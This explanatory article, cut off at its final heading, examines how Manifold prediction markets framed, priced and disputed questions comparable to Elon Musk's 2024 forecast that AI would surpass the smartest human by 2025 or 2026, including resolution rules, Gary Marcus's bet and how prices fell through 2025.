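# Manifold markets on Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than the smartest human by 2025 or 2026

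## What Musk said in 2024 and how Manifold tests a prediction

Manifold is a prediction market, a website where users write questions about the future and bet on the answers, mainly with a play currency called mana (Ṁ). A question's price at any moment serves as the bettors' joint estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. In March and April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, made the kind of bold, near-term forecast that Manifold's users like to bet on. He said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, or within two years. People in the field often call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, and Musk equated it with AI smarter than the smartest human.

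### The forecasts of March and April 2024

Musk first made the forecast in a post on X, the social network he owns. "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year," he wrote. He added that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than "all humans combined". Modern Ghana's *AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029* dates the post to 13 March 2024. The Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024) reported that he was responding to a clip from the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. He did not define "smarter" or propose a test.

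He returned to the subject on 8 April 2024, in a conversation with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth. The two spoke live on X's audio service, Spaces, according to the fund manager's *Elon Musk* (2024). Musk gave two answers on timing. The fullest text of one is in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, an open letter in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Musk a bet against it. Marcus quotes Musk's guess that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year". Musk added that in five years the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans. Marcus replied that he did not really understand the five-year prediction, and asked what sentient compute was.

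Musk based his prediction on growth in hardware. He said the amount of computing equipment dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, and he also cited many software breakthroughs. Between the interview and the end of 2025, the amount of equipment would grow by a factor of a little over 50 at tenfold a year, or about 200 at tenfold every nine months. Musk gave no rule for converting computing power into intelligence, so his prediction also depended on a guess about how much smarter the added equipment would make AI.

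Musk's other answer was about AGI. If AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", he told Tangen, "I think it's probably next year, within two years." Reuters reported the quote in a story that BusinessLIVE ran under the headline *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025*.

Musk also said that shortages might slow AI down. He said AI companies could not get enough Nvidia chips in 2023, the shortage was shifting to voltage transformers in 2024, and in "a year or two" it would be electricity. The Financial Times, in a report reposted as Today in the Markets' *Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year*, accordingly reported his forecast as being that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 so long as electricity and hardware kept up with demand. That condition is the newspaper's paraphrase and does not appear in Musk's quoted forecasts, so anyone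 turning them into a question could fairly leave it out.

### What "smarter" and "within two years" commit him to

"Smarter than any one human" and "smarter than the smartest human" can set different tests because human abilities do not fall on a single scale. The best mathematician alive is unlikely to be the best novelist, and whoever counts as the smartest human will lose to specialists in most fields. An AI could therefore be more capable overall than every individual person and still lose to some expert at some task. Such an AI would make Musk's claim true on a one-person reading, which compares it with each person overall, but not on an every-task reading, which requires it to match or beat the best human at every intellectual task.

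Musk's words support either reading, depending on the occasion. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him how soon AGI would come. Musk first proposed defining it as "smarter than the smartest human at anything," and Sorkin accepted, according to Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023). "At anything" sounds like the every-task reading. Musk didn't use those two words in his answers to Tangen, although the Financial Times described AGI as tools able to beat the most capable individuals in any domain. New Atlas reported that in a later talk, by video link to a conference in Riyadh, Musk said AI might match any human at any task in as little as one or two years. This is also a broad claim about tasks, but matching any human at a task is easier than beating the best one.

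The deadline is also unclear. "Next year", in a post from March 2024, ends on 31 December 2025. "Around the end of next year" points to the same date but allows for a slightly later one. "Within two years", counted from the interview, ends on 8 April 2026. Reuters reported this as "or by 2026", which could mean before that year begins or before it ends. Windows Central, citing Business Insider, gave the forecast as the end of 2026 but quoted Musk's "around the end of next year" in the same article. Counting 2025 as the first year and 2026 as the second could justify the end of 2026, which is almost nine months later than a strict count from the interview.

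Musk hedged every time, with "probably" or "my guess". "Probably" ordinarily means a chance of more than half. *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, an unsigned summary of a March 2024 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, is the one source with a number. It gives the end of 2025 as Musk's 50th-percentile date for AI better than any individual human. The figure deserves some caution because it doesn't come from a transcript, but it fits his wording elsewhere. A miss at the end of 2025 would count against Musk's judgment, but it wouldn't settle whether the guess was unreasonable when he made it, because events with a 50% or 60% chance often don't happen.

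Musk had also been moving his forecast earlier. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that he had just told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. About eighteen months later, at the DealBook Summit, he said it was less than three years away, according to a New York Times text that News Sniffer saved. That meant before December 2026. By March 2024 he had moved the date to 2025 and was giving 2029 as the year in which AI would surpass all of humanity combined. The Financial Times and *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) both compare the Tangen interview directly with the 2029 date, which makes the change look more sudden than it was.

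Morris adds that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell. For years he had promised self-driving Teslas. He had also promised a flight to Mars by 2024, and the Cybertruck came out more than two years late. This record gave bettors a reason to doubt him that had nothing to do with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Musk was still forecasting AGI within the year.

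### How a question becomes a price

Any Manifold user can turn a forecast into a question that people can bet on. The site's founders, James, Stephen and Austin, presented this as a break with older prediction markets, where a core team of moderators decided what to ask. They also let the user who wrote the question, called the creator, decide the answer. A creator supplies a title, a closing date and, ideally, resolution criteria, which describe what must happen for the question to resolve YES. Manifold advises creators in its FAQ to make these criteria clear, but lets them use their own judgment so that people can ask about things with no objective measure.

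Bettors buy shares in YES or NO, and when the question resolves, each correct share pays Ṁ1 and each wrong share pays nothing. The price of a YES share, read as a percentage, is the market's current probability. Buying YES raises it and buying NO lowers it. Manifold first matches a bet with limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a stated price. An automated market maker, a program that trades from a pool of mana attached to the question, fills the rest of the bet. The creator's fee starts the pool, and other users can add to it. When the pool is small, one large bet can move the probability a lot, at least until someone bets the other way.

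Suppose that a question on Musk's claim stands at 5% for YES. A NO share then costs about Ṁ0.95. If the answer is NO, it pays Ṁ1, a gain of Ṁ0.05 on Ṁ0.95, or about 5.3%. A bettor who stakes Ṁ950 gets roughly 1,000 NO shares and ends with either Ṁ1,000 or nothing. Somebody on the other side can buy 1,000 YES shares for about Ṁ50 and make twenty times the stake if AI comes through. (A real bet would do slightly worse, because it moves the price as it goes.)

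Whether NO is a good bet depends on p, the bettor's own probability of YES. A NO share is worth Ṁ(1 − p) on average, so buying one at Ṁ0.95 has a positive expected profit only if p is below 5%. At p = 1%, the expected profit is Ṁ0.04 a share, or about 4.2% of the stake. A bettor who agrees with Musk's "probably" puts p above 50%, so they value a YES share at more than Ṁ0.50 and should buy as many as possible at Ṁ0.05. The further the YES price falls below Ṁ0.50, the more traders disagree with Musk's hedged forecast.

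However, p is the probability that the question resolves YES, which includes the chance that the creator judges generously. Someone might give AI a 1% chance of passing the every-task test by the deadline, and think there is a 4% chance that the creator will accept something weaker and resolve YES anyway. A price of 5% would be exactly right for that person, but most of it would reflect their view of the creator rather than of AI.

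The time a market takes to resolve also affects its price. A gain of 5.3% between April 2024 and the end of 2025 comes to about 3% a year, a low return on mana that could go into more active questions. Traders may therefore leave a price at 5% even when they think 2% would be more accurate. Manifold reduces this problem by lending users mana against their open positions.

Users bet with mana (Ṁ), which they cannot turn into cash. New users receive Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more. Manifold maintains that competition for prestige is enough incentive, and it publishes a record of how often events at each probability came true across the site. This record is good evidence about questions with clear outcomes, but weaker evidence about a question whose answer may depend on what "smarter" means.

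### Who decides the answer

Trading stops when a question closes, but nobody gets paid until it resolves, and the creator can reopen it with a later closing date. The creator usually resolves the question to YES or NO. A creator who thinks the truth lies in between may resolve it to a percentage, though Manifold recommends this only with a good justification. If the creator resolved the question above to 30%, each YES share would pay Ṁ0.30 and each NO share Ṁ0.70. The cautious bettor who paid Ṁ0.95 for NO would lose about a quarter of the stake.

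Under Manifold's guidance, moderators can change an answer when a creator "blatantly misresolves" a question, meaning that everyone agrees the answer is wrong under the criteria. If the answer is open to interpretation and defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment but should let it stand. A vague question about AI being smarter than any human easily falls into this second category, because a creator could defend YES on one reading and NO on another.

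If a creator disappears and leaves a question whose criteria are hard to interpret, moderators should first try to reach the creator, and they can wait a couple of months for a reply. If they can't reach the creator, three moderators can resolve the question if all three agree that the case leans far enough towards one interpretation. Otherwise, it resolves N/A. Creators should prevent this situation by clarifying criteria that prove too vague, according to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*.

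An N/A resolution cancels the question. Everyone gets back the mana they put in, and anyone who had already sold at a profit loses that profit. For example, a user who bought 100 NO shares for Ṁ80 when YES stood at 20%, then sold them for Ṁ95 when YES had dropped to 5%, would lose the Ṁ15 profit despite having correctly predicted the price drop. Creators could once resolve questions N/A themselves. In May 2024, a month after the Tangen interview, Manifold said in an announcement quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten that creators would lose this option in typical cases, to limit abuse connected with these reversed profits. Moderators and staff now have that power.

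In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay posted on Manifold, the user dreev argues against refunding traders when a question turns out to be ambiguous. A creator who bet heavily on YES could, if the event doesn't happen, claim the question was ambiguous and call for refunds to avoid the loss. Even when everyone acts in good faith, traders who expect a refund have less reason to work out the right price. Dreev would rather see creators resolve to a percentage when neither side has clearly won, and advises traders to ask what the wording means before they bet.

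## How the questions were worded and why their criteria were disputed

Searches of Manifold and of saved copies of its pages found no question that tests Musk's 2024 forecasts. Such a question would have to choose between the every-task and one-person readings of his claim. Manifold users did write comparable questions about human-level AI with similar deadlines, and traders argued over problems that a question about Musk's claim would also face.

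One Manifold page, *AI Singularity (props)*, does cite Musk, but for his later claim that 2026 is the year of the singularity, a point at which AI progress would become too fast for people to follow. Bettors there can trade on whether xAI, OpenAI or Google DeepMind will officially announce, before 1 January 2027, that it has achieved AGI. A company could make that announcement without having AGI, or achieve AGI and not announce it. Musk, as xAI's founder, could probably bring about that company's announcement himself. An AI program manages the page, searching X and the web for context before it adds options, clarifies the criteria and resolves the bets.

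### Two readings of the same result

Suppose judges choose 20 intellectual tasks and test an AI against the best specialist in each. The AI wins 17 but loses at writing a novel, designing an experiment and learning an unfamiliar game. On the every-task reading, any one of these losses would make Musk's claim false.

Under the one-person reading, however, the claim is true because no single person is as capable as the AI. The AI beats the best specialist at 17 tasks, so it also beats everyone else at those tasks. Even someone who outdid it at the other three would lose to it overall, by 17 to 3.

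That score treats all the tasks as equally important. If the judges counted each of the three tasks the AI lost six times as much as each of the others, a person who beat the AI at all three would win by 18 to 17. Under the one-person reading, someone therefore has to choose both the tasks and their weights. Under the every-task reading, the weights don't matter, but the choice of tasks matters a great deal because adding one hard task can change the answer.

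Musk later used wording that favors the every-task reading. At a forum in September 2025, he said AI might be "smarter than any single human at anything as soon as next year," according to Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025). His 2023 DealBook definition also included the words "at anything." But he made the forum remark 17 months after the Tangen interview, with a later deadline and "might" instead of "probably," so it is only indirect evidence of what he meant in 2024.

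Others took the claim more loosely. In PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*, the AI investor Yigit Ihlamur said "Elon is right," then added that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas." If Musk meant that AI would be smarter at every task, Ihlamur was disagreeing with him.

The choice of reading also affects how hard the claim is to judge. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, rated Musk's post on X "mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". Jagged capabilities are very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. They mainly complicate the one-person reading, which requires weighing the strengths against the weaknesses. On the every-task reading, one clear weakness is enough to make the claim false.

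### Marcus's bet and the missing test

Gary Marcus based his bet on the every-task reading. He offered to bet Musk $1 million that no AI would surpass the smartest individual people by the end of 2025, and Damion Hankejh, an investor and chief executive of ingk.com, raised the offer to $10 million. In a follow-up essay, Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, he and Hankejh would need to show only one intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Marcus thought there were then probably hundreds of such tasks, and perhaps millions.

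Marcus listed 11 things ordinary people do that he doubted AI would manage by the deadline. They included learning a new video game within hours, following the plot of an unfamiliar film, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. He added three achievements of the most skilled people: Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. He accepted that AI might manage some of these by the end of 2025, but not all.

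The list is broader than his own interpretation of the claim. Seven of the 11 everyday tasks require a body or a vehicle, including babysitting, cleaning a house and riding a mountain bike off-road. Musk could reasonably have answered that a machine can be smarter than a person without being able to ride a bicycle. Removing those seven would still leave Marcus several possible counterexamples, but he and Musk would have had to agree on which tasks counted as intellectual before betting.

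Readers who commented on the offer raised this problem. One thought that reasonable people might be arguing by the end of 2025 that AGI had arrived even if it hadn't, so the bettors would need an objective benchmark. Another called the bet meaningless without a test, and pointed out that "any individual human" could literally include people with severe mental disabilities, which would make the bar extremely low. The reply was that Musk probably hadn't meant anything so weak.

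Musk did not respond to the offer in the days that followed, and his representatives did not answer the Wall Street Journal's questions about it. One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept. Marcus, who did not name the site, reported that 93%, himself included, thought Musk would not. Musk's willingness to bet depends on much more than his confidence in AI, so this figure doesn't measure how likely people thought his forecast was to come true.

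Marcus later agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, on more carefully written terms. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and a panel of judges will decide how many of them AI can perform. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even.

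The threshold of eight out of ten falls between the two readings. It allows an AI two failures, while Marcus's offer to Musk allowed none, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the AI is more capable overall. If the same 80% threshold were applied to the AI that won 17 of 20 tasks, it would pass with 85%.

### Leaving the decision to the creator or to experts

The creator of a Manifold question can promise to use their own judgment instead of writing a test. JacobPfau partly did this in *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, which compares AI with the users of Metaculus, another forecasting site. He told traders that the answer might depend on how likely he thought it was that AI had done better. He had also promised not to bet on the question, though he later regretted that promise. Not betting removes the obvious temptation to judge in favor of his own bet,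 but traders still have to guess what will convince him.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, by the user vicli (display name VictorLi), would resolve YES if weak AGI had arrived by the deadline and "industry experts" agreed that it had. Requiring experts to agree should make the decision depend less on one person's judgment. Vicli linked to a Metaculus question on the date of "weakly general AI" but did not say whether that question's detailed test applied.

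*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Metaculus definition with the same elements that vicli's traders discussed. A single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation, score at least 600 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, do well on a set of language puzzles, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It can't need excessive training data or be just four separate programs joined together. The post describes this standard as easier to meet than full human-level intelligence, so it is much easier than what Musk predicted.

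One trader bought Ṁ500 of NO because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements. But vicli had said in the comments that expert consensus would decide the question, and another trader pointed this out to someone worried about the SAT rule. People who had read only the description could have been betting on a stricter question than the one vicli intended to judge.

BrandonNorman objected to relying on experts, arguing that people in the industry would exaggerate what their products could do: "It's like asking the car salesmen how good the car is." He wanted a scientific test instead, such as the Turing test. ProjectVictory replied that the Turing test wasn't well defined either, and that ChatGPT had already passed some versions. He also noted that language models were doing surprisingly well on tests while struggling in actual use.

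In an earlier exchange, NoaNabeshima asked what would happen if experts thought an AI could pass the test but nobody had tried it. Vicli answered that the question would resolve YES if he believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He admitted that this majority was "a vague measure" and said he would use common sense. The decision therefore still rested largely with Vicli, who was also betting on the question.

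Vicli himself expected weak AGI to exist by the deadline, but he bet NO because he doubted that the experts would recognize it. The price in such a market can therefore be far from traders' forecasts about AI. For example, a trader who gives weak AGI an 80% chance of arriving, and a 25% chance that most experts will say so if it does, should value YES at 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%.

### Putting it to a vote

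The user SneakySly based the Manifold question *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"* on a podcast remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that such a system could be two or three years away. SneakySly wrote the question about two and a half years before its deadline, the end of 2025, and promised to let other Manifold users decide the result in a week-long poll at the close, on whether "AGI as smart as a 'generally educated human'" existed. The market would resolve YES if the poll result was YES, and NO otherwise.

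Amodei's claim sets a lower bar than Musk's, because an AI could be as smart as a generally educated person and still fall well short of the smartest human. If people judged both claims consistently, Musk's could be true only if Amodei's was too.

Several traders thought SneakySly had made Amodei's claim harder to satisfy. One quoted the interview, in which Amodei described a model that would seem like a generally well-educated human to somebody who talked to it for an hour or so. The poll added the term "AGI", which another trader took to mean a system that can do anything an average person can. A third suggested replacing "an AGI" with "an AI". Voters might also answer a question about Musk differently depending on whether it used the term "AGI" or the phrase "smarter than the smartest human".

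Traders also had to predict how the voters would behave. One expected the technology to arrive but bought NO because he thought "too few will admit it." Another thought people would raise their standards as AI improved, so voters would not consider an AI from the end of 2025 to be AGI, even though people at the time of the comment would have.

Doubts about the poll, which would decide who got paid, also came from the NO side. In an older part of the Manifold thread, Joshua was confident that the claim would be false but wasn't sure he trusted voters to say so. One reply was that the poll would probably "model reality". Another trader proposed a firmer standard, under which the answer should be NO for as long as most people could solve simple text-based tasks that the best language models couldn't. Someone else thought that any objective standard would already have produced a YES.

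### A definition whose author left

A written definition ought to reduce these arguments. RemNi used one for a series of 25 questions, with deadlines from before 2024 to before 2048. One of them, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, describes AGI as a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can." It must also be able to reason, plan, understand complex ideas, "learn quickly, and learn from experience." The answer is YES if somebody creates such a system and publicly announces it before the deadline.

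On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, TimothyJohnson5c16 said AGI meant human level at everything, but that it was unclear whether this meant "average human" or "best human". If it meant the best human, the definition would closely match the strict, every-task reading of Musk's claim. An AI that only matched the average person would meet the easier definition without showing that Musk was right.

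When a trader asked how the series would track AGI, its creator, RemNi, replied that they had not yet found a clear set of criteria that seemed right, and promised to link to a list or write one. RemNi later deleted their account without adding a list to the description.

Dreev, whose essay on N/A resolutions warned about ambiguous questions, was one of the moderators who tried to work out what to do. He first asked whether the series could follow one of two Metaculus questions. He later suggested another Manifold question, based on an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. In the strict version he had in mind, the judges would be experts in AI, and the humans they compared with the machine would be experts in science or mathematics.

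Traders doubted that such a test would measure the right thing. Judges who knew the weaknesses of current models could fill it with trick questions, and some people would fail too if the judges suspected them of being machines. One trader expected the first AGIs to come from companies that train their models not to deceive, which would make them bad at pretending to be human. Another worried that an AI might clearly be smart enough before anyone had run the test, so bettors would be predicting when someone would organize it. Looser versions of the test were too easy to pass, and a trader linked to a study in which participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the real person 73% of the time.

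From the start, dreev had also proposed the "drop-in remote worker", which he took from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Under this definition, AGI would do everything a remote employee does on a computer, from video calls to writing code, at least as well as humans. Some traders preferred this definition. MalachiteEagle objected that an AI could do such a job without learning quickly or from experience, both of which RemNi's text required.

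Even that phrase had several possible meanings. Primer pointed out that it might require a system to keep retraining itself, or might only require extensive note-taking, like that of a Claude model then playing Pokémon. Primer preferred to cancel the whole series as N/A and start again with clearer questions. Others opposed this because it would take back profits that traders had made years earlier.

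The moderator, dreev, also had a stake in the outcome. In the same Manifold thread, he disclosed that he was betting heavily on NO and said he expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test. He leaned towards the Turing test partly so that nobody could accuse him of favoring his own bets, but thought most traders wouldn't want it. One trader suggested involving moderators who had no positions in the series, because people were already trading on which replacement criteria might be chosen.

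On 2 November 2025, the moderator Stralor added a rule to the page for RemNi's Manifold question, which had a 2027 deadline. If another question, about the year AGI would arrive, resolved NO for 2027 and every earlier year, RemNi's would resolve NO too. If it resolved YES, the moderators would "dig into the nitty gritty". The rule gave traders a clear condition for NO but left the conditions for YES open, which works only while almost everyone agrees that AGI hasn't arrived.

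### Why some traders preferred loose criteria

The test in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* is much more precise than RemNi's description. Three expert interviewers spend two hours giving the same exam to an AI and three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, and try to choose questions that favor the humans. However, the exam covers only academic questions, and beating three students would not show that an AI was smarter than everyone.

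A trader on Manifold's *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?* objected to the seemingly simpler solution of using an IQ score, which puts people on a single scale. The trader argued that the scale works for humans because their scores correlate well with other things people care about, and that there is no reason to expect the same of a very different kind of mind. An IQ of 25, the trader wrote, would be a very poor description of a chimpanzee's abilities, some of which exceed those of humans.

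Loose criteria avoid committing everyone to a test that may later look irrelevant. The creator of Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* wanted to learn which definition people would eventually settle on, so the question repeats a poll every year until more than half of respondents say AGI existed in the previous year. Another Manifold question, on how soon superintelligence would follow AGI, uses monthly polls for a similar reason. Its description criticizes other markets for using "arbitrary resolution criteria chosen by a single person". When that market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed, and the trend pointed to a consensus by February 2025.

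Some of RemNi's traders defended brevity too. MalachiteEagle thought the description achieved more in three sentences than the Metaculus questions did in three pages, because it named an ability that the longer tests left out. Another trader was happy to wait until AGI's arrival was obvious to ordinary people. That standard is reasonable when an AI clearly has or clearly hasn't surpassed everyone at everything, but it helps much less with an AI that wins 17 tasks out of 20. Voters and moderators would then have to choose between the every-task and one-person readings after traders had already bet.

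## Prices in 2024 and 2025, and the outcome at the first deadline

Manifold had no question on Musk's own words, so the nearest guide to what its bettors thought of his forecast is two comparable questions that shared his first deadline, the end of 2025. SneakySly's question depended on a poll about AGI as smart as a "generally educated human". RemNi's question depended on the announcement of a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. In April 2025, bettors gave SneakySly's question a 43% chance of resolving YES and RemNi's a 5% chance.

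### Two prices for one deadline

These figures for 2025 come from saved copies of the two pages. The last column includes every purchase and sale, so it exceeds the amount at risk at any one time.

| Saved copy | Question | YES price | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, February | SneakySly's | 57% | 243 | Ṁ57,000 |
| Manifold, April | SneakySly's | 43% | 251 | Ṁ59,000 |
| Manifold, May | SneakySly's | 49% | 260 | Ṁ62,000 |
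| Manifold, 13 December | SneakySly's | 7% | 280 | Ṁ76,000 |
| Manifold, April | RemNi's | 5% | 316 | Ṁ230,000 |
| Manifold, 1 November | RemNi's | 1.1% | 341 | Ṁ290,000 |

The probability on SneakySly's question was much lower in early 2024, before Musk's post on X, when a trader's comment on the Manifold page put it at 24%. The trader also cited two markets on whether language models would still fail simple text-based tasks that most people can solve. Bettors there put the chance that the models would no longer fail such tasks at 4% by the end of 2025 and 33% by the end of 2026. Bettors therefore considered a favorable vote far more likely than an end to those failures.

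Over the next year the price more than doubled. In early 2025 one trader bought Ṁ500 of YES at 61% and called the claim "clearly already true". A skeptic replied by asking how many l's there are in "allele", the kind of spelling question that language models often got wrong. Other traders were impressed by OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One said o1 had outscored every human on a Turkish medical exam.

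SneakySly's question was easier to satisfy than Musk's claim, so its price was an upper limit on the chance that he was right. In February 2025 that limit was 57%, too high to be much use. RemNi's question gives a much lower limit on the every-task reading. An AI that matches or beats the best human at every intellectual task can perform any such task a human can, so bettors who gave that weaker achievement a 5% chance should have given Musk's forecast less. The limit is imperfect because RemNi also required a public announcement. It doesn't apply to the one-person reading, because an AI might outdo each individual overall and still lack the ability to learn from experience, which RemNi's text required.

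RemNi's bettors mostly expected AGI to arrive, but later. In April 2025, prices across the Manifold series were 19% for AGI before 2027, 52% before 2029 and 90% before 2048.

### Why the prices fell

The price of SneakySly's market fell from 57% in February to 7% in December. The approaching deadline could account for nearly all of that drop, even if bettors' confidence in AI barely changed. Suppose that bettors in mid-February thought AGI had the same chance of arriving in each remaining month. A 57% chance over ten and a half months implies a monthly chance of about 7.7%, because 1 − 0.923^10.5 ≈ 0.57. If AGI still hadn't arrived, the same monthly chance would give 49% in mid-April and 45% in mid-May, against actual prices of 43% and 49%. By 13 December, with only about 0.6 of a month left, it would give 1 − 0.923^0.6, or roughly 5%.

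The same calculation fits RemNi's question even better. A price of 5% in mid-April should fall to 1.2% by 1 November, and the actual price was 1.1%. The calculation is also more natural for RemNi's question because it depended on somebody building a new system, whereas several of SneakySly's YES bettors thought the system already existed and were waiting for voters to agree.

Two large bets on NO, rather than the approaching deadline, lowered the probability on RemNi's question in March 2025. A bet of Ṁ4,000 took it from 10% to 5%, and another of Ṁ1,250, at about the same time, took it from 9% to 5%. The larger bet bought about 4,300 NO shares at an average of about Ṁ0.925 each, and would make a profit of roughly Ṁ320 if AGI didn't arrive in the following nine and a half months.

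Traders were then arguing about how to judge the series after RemNi's departure, and this may have affected the price as much as any news about AI. On the Manifold page for the version with a 2027 deadline, someone asked why that price had fallen too. Dulaman first blamed fading hype, saying that excitement had been very high after OpenAI announced o3 and died down as people tried newer models such as GPT-5. But Dulaman then noticed that the drop came before o3's release on 16 April 2025. Another trader suggested that people had realized moderators would now decide the answer and would be "predictably more conservative". If so, part of the fall had nothing to do with AI's abilities.

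### How much a low price can show

Manifold reported on its question pages that its forecasts were on average within four percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 57%, but it could mean that the true probability behind a forecast of 5% was 1% or 9%.

Two distortions also pull such prices in opposite directions. SahilDeshmukh, a trader on RemNi's 2027 question, was surprised that the series stood so high and said the only reasonable bet, for someone with more mana and the patience to wait, was to put everything on NO. When people like him stay out, the price remains above what they believe it should be. He also thought that if AGI did arrive, "we're all done for anyways", so having mana would be pointless. That discourages people from buying YES. A YES share is worth only about Ṁ0.05 to a bettor who gives AGI a 10% chance but expects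 mana to be worth half as much to them if it comes.

Uncertainty about the voters is a better explanation than either distortion for why more people didn't buy NO on SneakySly's question in mid-December, when it stood at 7%. A NO share cost Ṁ0.93 and would pay Ṁ1 if the vote went against AGI. That was a 7.5% return within about a month, so waiting was no longer much of a deterrent.

The stakes were also small. Trading on SneakySly's question totaled Ṁ76,000 by mid-December, as much as Manifold gives to 76 new users. When stakes are small, traders have less reason to study a question closely, and one determined person can move the price, as happened with the Ṁ4,000 bet.

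### Musk moves the date

Musk's claims in 2025 combined greater confidence with later dates. On 9 July, less than six months before the first deadline, he presented xAI's new model, Grok 4, as "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", Fortune (2025) reported. He also called it the smartest AI in the world. Even if both statements were true, they fell short of his forecast, because "almost all" leaves some students ahead of Grok and the smartest human need not be a graduate student. The word "simultaneously" best fits the one-person reading, because it implies a comparison across all disciplines, and a physicist who may beat the model in physics will probably lose to it in law and medicine.

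The same year, Musk said that "digital superintelligence" "may happen" in 2025 and, if it didn't, would come "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his definition of it as "smarter than any human at anything". He was less confident about 2025 than in his 2024 post, which said "probably", but he was certain about 2026. RemNi had also written questions on artificial superintelligence (ASI), and in April 2025 the Manifold price for ASI before 2027 was 6%. RemNi's definition may differ from Musk's, but that alone can't explain the gap between 6% and certainty.

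Musk was again uncertain in September 2025, when he said on the All-In podcast that AI could be more intelligent than any individual human by 2026 and than all of humanity combined by 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025). Both dates were a year later than the ones he had given in March 2024, which were 2025 and 2029.

The phrase "by 2026" could itself have caused a dispute on Manifold. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* relies on a scored test of mental abilities, which should remove much of the argument about what AGI means. But a trader still asked whether a release in July 2027 would count as "by 2027". The creator said it wouldn't, because "by" meant "before". Under that rule, the deadline for "by 2026" would have been the end of 2025, but Musk evidently meant some time during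 2026.

Traders could have used Musk's record outside AI as a base rate. Morris put the Cybertruck's delay at more than two years, and a similar delay would move an AI forecast for the end of 2025 into 2028. One truck's delay is weak evidence about a different technology, but it would have been enough reason to treat Musk's "probably" as less than an even chance.

### AI at the end of 2025

AI models improved quickly in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that when the year began there was no GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jessica Taylor, who compiled *2025 in AI predictions*, underestimated the progress herself. In 2023 she set a puzzle that asked for a 20-word sequence with particular patterns of repeated words. She expected that by 2025 models might solve that exact puzzle but would still fail at something similar that people find easy,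 and she later marked this forecast false.

She evaluated 12 forecasts about 2025 and rated ten false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. She warned that the sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

Several of these failed predictions are relevant to Musk's. One forecaster expected a model to score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. The highest score was 37.2%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Another gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million award. None did in 2025. A person had already solved one of the seven, so the best human was still ahead on this task.

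Marcus did better with his 2025 prediction that, by the end of that year, no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Taylor judged him correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not four of the ten. This was strong evidence against Musk's claim if it is read as covering every task.

Some abilities, such as programming, were hard to score. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor rated this "False in the relevant sense", and added that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. A model may write most of a program's code while people still decide what the program should do and find out why it fails. Whether the model is the better programmer depends on which part of the job is counted. Because AI's abilities were uneven in this way, Taylor rated Musk's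 claim "mostly false".

After the deadline, people still disagreed about whether AI had met the lower standard of human-level intelligence. A trader on the Manifold page for RemNi's 2027 question linked to a Nature article of 2 February 2026, which argued that it had. Someone persuaded by that article could have voted YES in SneakySly's poll without accepting Musk's claim.

### How the questions ended

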